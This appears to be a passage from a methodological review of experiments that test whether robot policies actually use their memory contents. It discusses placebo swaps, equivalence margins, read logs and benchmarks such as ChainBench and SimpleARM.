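The equivalence test for fact specificity in Remember Color used a margin of 7.5 points in either direction. Averaged over the versions with three and five colours, θ was 1.03 points, with an interval from −2.3 to +4.4, so the result passed. This rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Different-fact swaps changed only 14.2% of outcomes, so the margin was about half that rate. At the upper end of the interval, nearly a third of the changes could still be due to the fact. In the researchers' simulations, the test declared equivalence 29% of the time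 when the true effect was 5 points.

### The same fact from another episode

These are the numbers of changed outcomes in both versions of the task:

| Change to the memory | Three colours, 193 pairs | Five colours, 195 pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest change | | | 46 (11.9%) |
| Same-fact swap | 28 | 23 | 51 (13.1%) |
| Different-fact swap | 31 | 24 | 55 (14.2%) |

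Putting the wrong colour in the robot's memory changed one outcome in seven, but a record with the right colour changed almost as many, and so did a numerical change too small to affect any fact. The wrong-colour result therefore does not by itself show that the robot uses the colour in its memory. The exact repeat changed nothing, so a researcher who saw only the first and last rows would probably conclude that it does.

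The 11.9% doesn't isolate the effect of the numerical change, because the smallest change and both swaps went through a routine that installs new contents in the memory, while the exact repeat skipped it. The routine may account for some of the 46 changes. Using it to write the original numbers back would separate the two effects, much as Aamir and Bin Adil used the software that supports hooks for both of their conditions.

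Some attempts are evidently very sensitive to small changes. The swaps caused changes about three times as often among the 46 pairs that the smallest change had already altered. A slightly different first movement changes the next camera image, which changes the next movement, and the arm may end up at another cube.

This policy was also a poor subject for the test. In a separate run with the same kind of memory, it succeeded in 32.5% of attempts with three colours (33.3% by guessing) and 23.0% with five (20% by guessing). A robot that barely uses the colour it has just seen is unlikely to use one from an earlier attempt, so the result provides little evidence about memory in a policy that can do the task.

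The robot also did not receive the swaps in full. The researchers installed the replacement records once, at the start of the second attempt, and the robot then wrote new observations over some of them. In 70–83% of attempts, depending on the task and swap, every decision drew on at least one replacement record that was still unmodified. These percentages probably understate how much of the swapped content the robot received, because a merged record keeps six of its eight replaced fields.

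Luo and colleagues checked that their measure could detect an effect by adding an artificial, colour-dependent nudge to the robot's movements after the policy had chosen them. They could detect the nudge when it was large enough to raise θ to about 7 points, but not when it was smaller, with estimates of about 2 points. Because the nudge bypassed the memory, this confirms only that the success rate can reflect such an effect.

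### Placebo content

A same-fact swap works somewhat like a placebo in a drug trial, which matches the treatment in everything except the active ingredient. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applies the idea to language models that write programs. When a program fails its tests, developers often show the model the error and ask it to try again. The model may learn from the error, or it may benefit from a longer, more structured prompt whatever the error is.

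İşcan compared real error information with two placebos. One kept the layout of the prompt but replaced the facts about the error with an empty block of the same shape. The other used plausible error facts from a different programming task. The model got four tries per task in each condition. The results would count as evidence that the content helps only if real error information beat both the baseline and the placebos by margins set in advance.

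On 40 difficult tasks, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 10 with real error information and 12 with the empty block. The study then tested the same question with error information trained into adapter weights. One adapter trained on 1,964 examples that paired tasks with their real errors, and a placebo adapter trained on the same errors shuffled among the tasks. The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo.

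İşcan stresses that this is not evidence of equivalence, and 40 tasks could hardly provide it. If real errors had helped with two additional tasks and hurt none, the one-sided p-value would be 0.25. Getting below 0.05 would take five such gains without a loss. The counts also come from a first set of tests, because the plan was to run the hidden tests only if the first results were positive.

A placebo can fail by removing too much. In a pilot, the empty prompt also left out the programming task, so real errors would have looked helpful regardless of their content. İşcan noticed this and restored the task before the main comparison.

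Robot memories can show placebo effects too. Luo and colleagues trained the memory components of one policy and measured the policy's error in predicting the movements in demonstrations it had not trained on. The error was 0.228 with an empty memory, 0.123 with the correct memory and 0.148 with a memory from a different episode. The wrong memory therefore gave about three-quarters of the benefit of the correct one.

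When this policy controlled a simulated robot, it succeeded in 10.2% of attempts with its memory and 18.4% with the memory empty. In 500 pairs of attempts, the memory turned 80 successes into failures and 39 failures into successes. The policy therefore responds to having a memory, even though the memory lowers its success rate. This may be because it trained with records of expert demonstrations and then had to read records of its own, clumsier attempts, but the researchers did not test this.

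The evidence that memory helps is stronger in the blacked-out shell game. In a larger run of 400 pairs, blocking the memory lost 21 successes and gained 4. Shuffling the numbers within each stored record, which preserves their average and spread, lost 23 and gained 4. The smallest change lost 3 and gained 1, and here the replacements reached the robot every time. Since a shuffled record was no better than none, the benefit seems to depend on what the record contains and not just on having some input.

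But shuffling destroys everything in the record, so we can't tell whether the robot was using the location of the right cup. The task is also lenient, because the robot succeeds if it touches the right cup, even if it touched a wrong one first. In a separate test with the camera on, the robot reached the right cup first in only about half of its successful attempts.

### When the present already contains the past

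Blocking a memory has little effect if the robot can get the same information by looking. Remember Color has this problem, since the second attempt shows the coloured cube again. Many policies that receive the last few camera frames have it too, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured this overlap in Octo, a robot policy that receives the current frame and the previous one. Probes on the tokens for the previous frame recovered what it showed with an R² of 0.39. They then predicted the previous frame from the current one with a linear formula, subtracted the prediction, and trained probes to recover the remainder. The best R² in 81 versions of this test was 0.019. Linear probes therefore found almost nothing in Octo's representation of the past that the current frame doesn't show.

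They also tested whether Octo uses the past. They replaced the activity of the history tokens with activity from another episode and measured how far the commanded movement shifted. Octo generates movements from random noise, so replacing the activity with itself also shifted the command, by about 0.15 on their scale. They subtracted this shift from every result, then repeated the test with the current frame blacked out.

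| Layer of the replacement | Shift, current frame clear | Shift, current frame black | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | +0.125 (0.085 to 0.168) |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | +0.054 (0.028 to 0.079) |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 (−0.023 to 0.014) |

Liao and Cao's figures support the claim that Octo relies more on the past when the current frame is almost entirely missing, but not their stronger conclusion that it uses the past only then. Replacing the past at layer 0 still shifted the command by 0.356 when the current frame was clear, about three-quarters as much as when it was black.

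They also describe layer 6 as the point where the network stops depending on history. The network does stop depending on the history tokens there, but attention may already have copied whatever the network needs from them. The object tokens in Huang and Chang's counting network behaved the same way.

The self-replacement corrects for random noise but not for the disturbance of inserting a different scene. A same-fact swap would measure that disturbance. For example, the replacement could be a frame from another episode in which the arm and the target object are in the same positions.

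Another policy, CronusVLA, provides better evidence that the content of the history matters. Its past frames also contained almost no unique information, but inserting another episode's history moved its commands towards those appropriate to that episode, and by more than a random comparison did. CronusVLA also relied on history less when the current frame was black, whereas Octo relied on it more. All of these tests used recorded images and no robot moved, so we don't know whether any of the shifts would change task success.

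### A task that needs memory

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called ChainBench to remove the overlap between past and present. In each chain of episodes, the robot first sees which of two drawers an object belongs to. Several more episodes in the same scene then add other records. Finally, the robot must choose between the closed drawers, which look the same whichever one is correct. The VLA π0.5 then carries out the choice with its weights frozen.

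| Condition, 202 chains | Correct drawer chosen | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Reads blocked | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Records shuffled between chains | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| First fact only, ignoring updates | 52.0% | 39.1% |
| Full memory | 100% | 74.3% |
| Correct answer supplied | 100% | 74.3% |

Without memory, the robot chose the correct drawer in 107 of 202 chains, about as often as by guessing, and completed the task in 79 of them. With memory, it chose correctly in all 202 and completed 150. The 71 additional completions came from the 95 chains where it had chosen the wrong drawer without memory. The 52 failures with memory all happened after a correct choice, so better memory could not have prevented them. Shuffled records were no better than none, which rules out a placebo effect.

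The 100% in the first column is a real result, but the equal success rates in the last two rows are not an independent finding. The researchers recorded the arm opening each drawer once per chain and reused the recordings in every condition, so two conditions with the same choices must have the same success rate.

The reader in this result is a simple one, though. It is a short script that compares the image features in the stored record with averages from other chains and picks the closest match. The researchers also decided in advance that the memory would contain the latest record, not outdated ones. In a larger test of choices alone, with 403 chains, this setup chose correctly 49 points more often than having no memory. When the script had to search a memory that also contained similar records from other chains, the advantage was only 6 points, with an interval that included zero. Finding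 the right record may therefore be much harder than using it, although the two setups also differed in a filter.

Outdated records were worse than no records. In 97 chains the object changed drawers partway through, and a memory that still listed the old drawer led to the wrong choice every time.

In the scripted reader's 401 chains, the exact repeat, the smallest change and the same-fact swap altered no choices, and the different-fact swap altered all 401, so θ was 100 points. This is expected of a script that only looks up a fact, so the result is useful mainly as a positive control. It shows the result the protocol gives when a system uses its memory for the facts in it.

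Luo and colleagues did not test whether the swaps affected the arm's success at the task, because its outcomes were too variable. Giving π0.5 exactly the same instruction again changed about 27% of outcomes. In one run, editing a single byte of the instruction changed 25% of them. Without the exact repeat for comparison, that would look like strong sensitivity to wording.

The researchers also devised the protocol's four questions after all the experiments had finished: whether memory helps, when it helps, whether changing it matters, and whether the facts matter. Many of the individual experiments had criteria fixed in advance, including the 7.5-point margin, but the rules for combining the results into a verdict on memory use have not yet been tested on new data.

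### Written but never read

Some memory systems log what the robot reads, and checking that log can be a simpler way to settle whether the robot uses its memory than swapping the memory's contents. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SimpleARM. Separate software tracks details such as which container hides an object, how often an event has happened and what route a demonstration followed. It passes a record to the robot's frozen policy only when the next step depends on that record.

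On two tasks, the software wrote notes about the demonstration in 92–96% of episodes, but the robot never read them. Removing the notes did not change performance on either task. Both tasks did depend on separate records of which objects the demonstrator had handled. Removing those records lowered success by 34 points on one task and 52 on the other. A researcher who found the notes in storage could easily have credited them with the robot's success.

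Zhang and colleagues also removed the tools that keep track of which object is which. The damage depended on whether the robot read the resulting records:

| Records of object identity | Tools on | Tools removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read before acting, 4 tasks | 147 of 200 | 49 of 200 | −49.0 points |
| Kept but not read, 4 tasks | 154 of 200 | 157 of 200 | +1.5 points |

The second row is a useful control because the tools were running in those tasks too. If removing them had disrupted the robot generally, success should have dropped there as well.

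The robot did worse when it read its memory more often. Overall success fell by 11.9 points when a language model decided at every step whether to consult the memory. In a task that involves counting swings, reads of object records rose from zero to 29 per episode, and success fell by 38 points. The extra records sometimes replaced correct positions from the current image.

The study also measured how much outcomes vary without an intervention. In SimpleARM, two runs of equivalent versions of the system, with the same memory reads in all 2,400 episodes, differed in 11.9% of outcomes, although average success changed by only 0.42 points. An intervention that changed 11.9% of outcomes there would therefore be indistinguishable from background variation. The smallest intervention in Remember Color happened to change the same percentage of outcomes, but that change was a clear effect of the intervention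 because an exact repeat of the Remember Color run changed none.

### Matching conditions to rival explanations

Each condition helps answer particular objections. The first six rows of this table apply to claims that a robot uses the facts in its memory, and the last four to claims that it does not.

| Rival explanation | Condition or check | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes vary from run to run anyway | Exact repeat | Far fewer outcomes change than after the intervention |
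| Any tiny disturbance, or the installation routine, changes the outcome | Smallest change, installed by the same routine | It changes far fewer outcomes than a different-fact swap |
| Any record from another episode disrupts the robot | Same-fact swap | It changes far fewer outcomes than a different-fact swap |
| Extra input or computation helps, whatever it contains | Placebo content of the same form | Real content does better |
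| Memory improved the movements, not the choice | Scoring choices separately from task success | Correct choices become more common |
| The robot can see the answer in the current view | Reads blocked, in a task that hides the answer | Choices fall to the level of guessing |
| The replacement never reached the decision | Log of what the robot reads | Every decision reads a replaced record |
| The robot chose correctly but failed in its movements | Correct answer supplied | Success is high, so poor movements can't hide a benefit |
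| Gains and losses cancel out, or the experiment is too small | Paired counts and an equivalence test | Few pairs change, and the interval fits inside a narrow margin |
| Another module supplies the same information | Factorial design that disables both | Disabling both does no more damage than disabling either |
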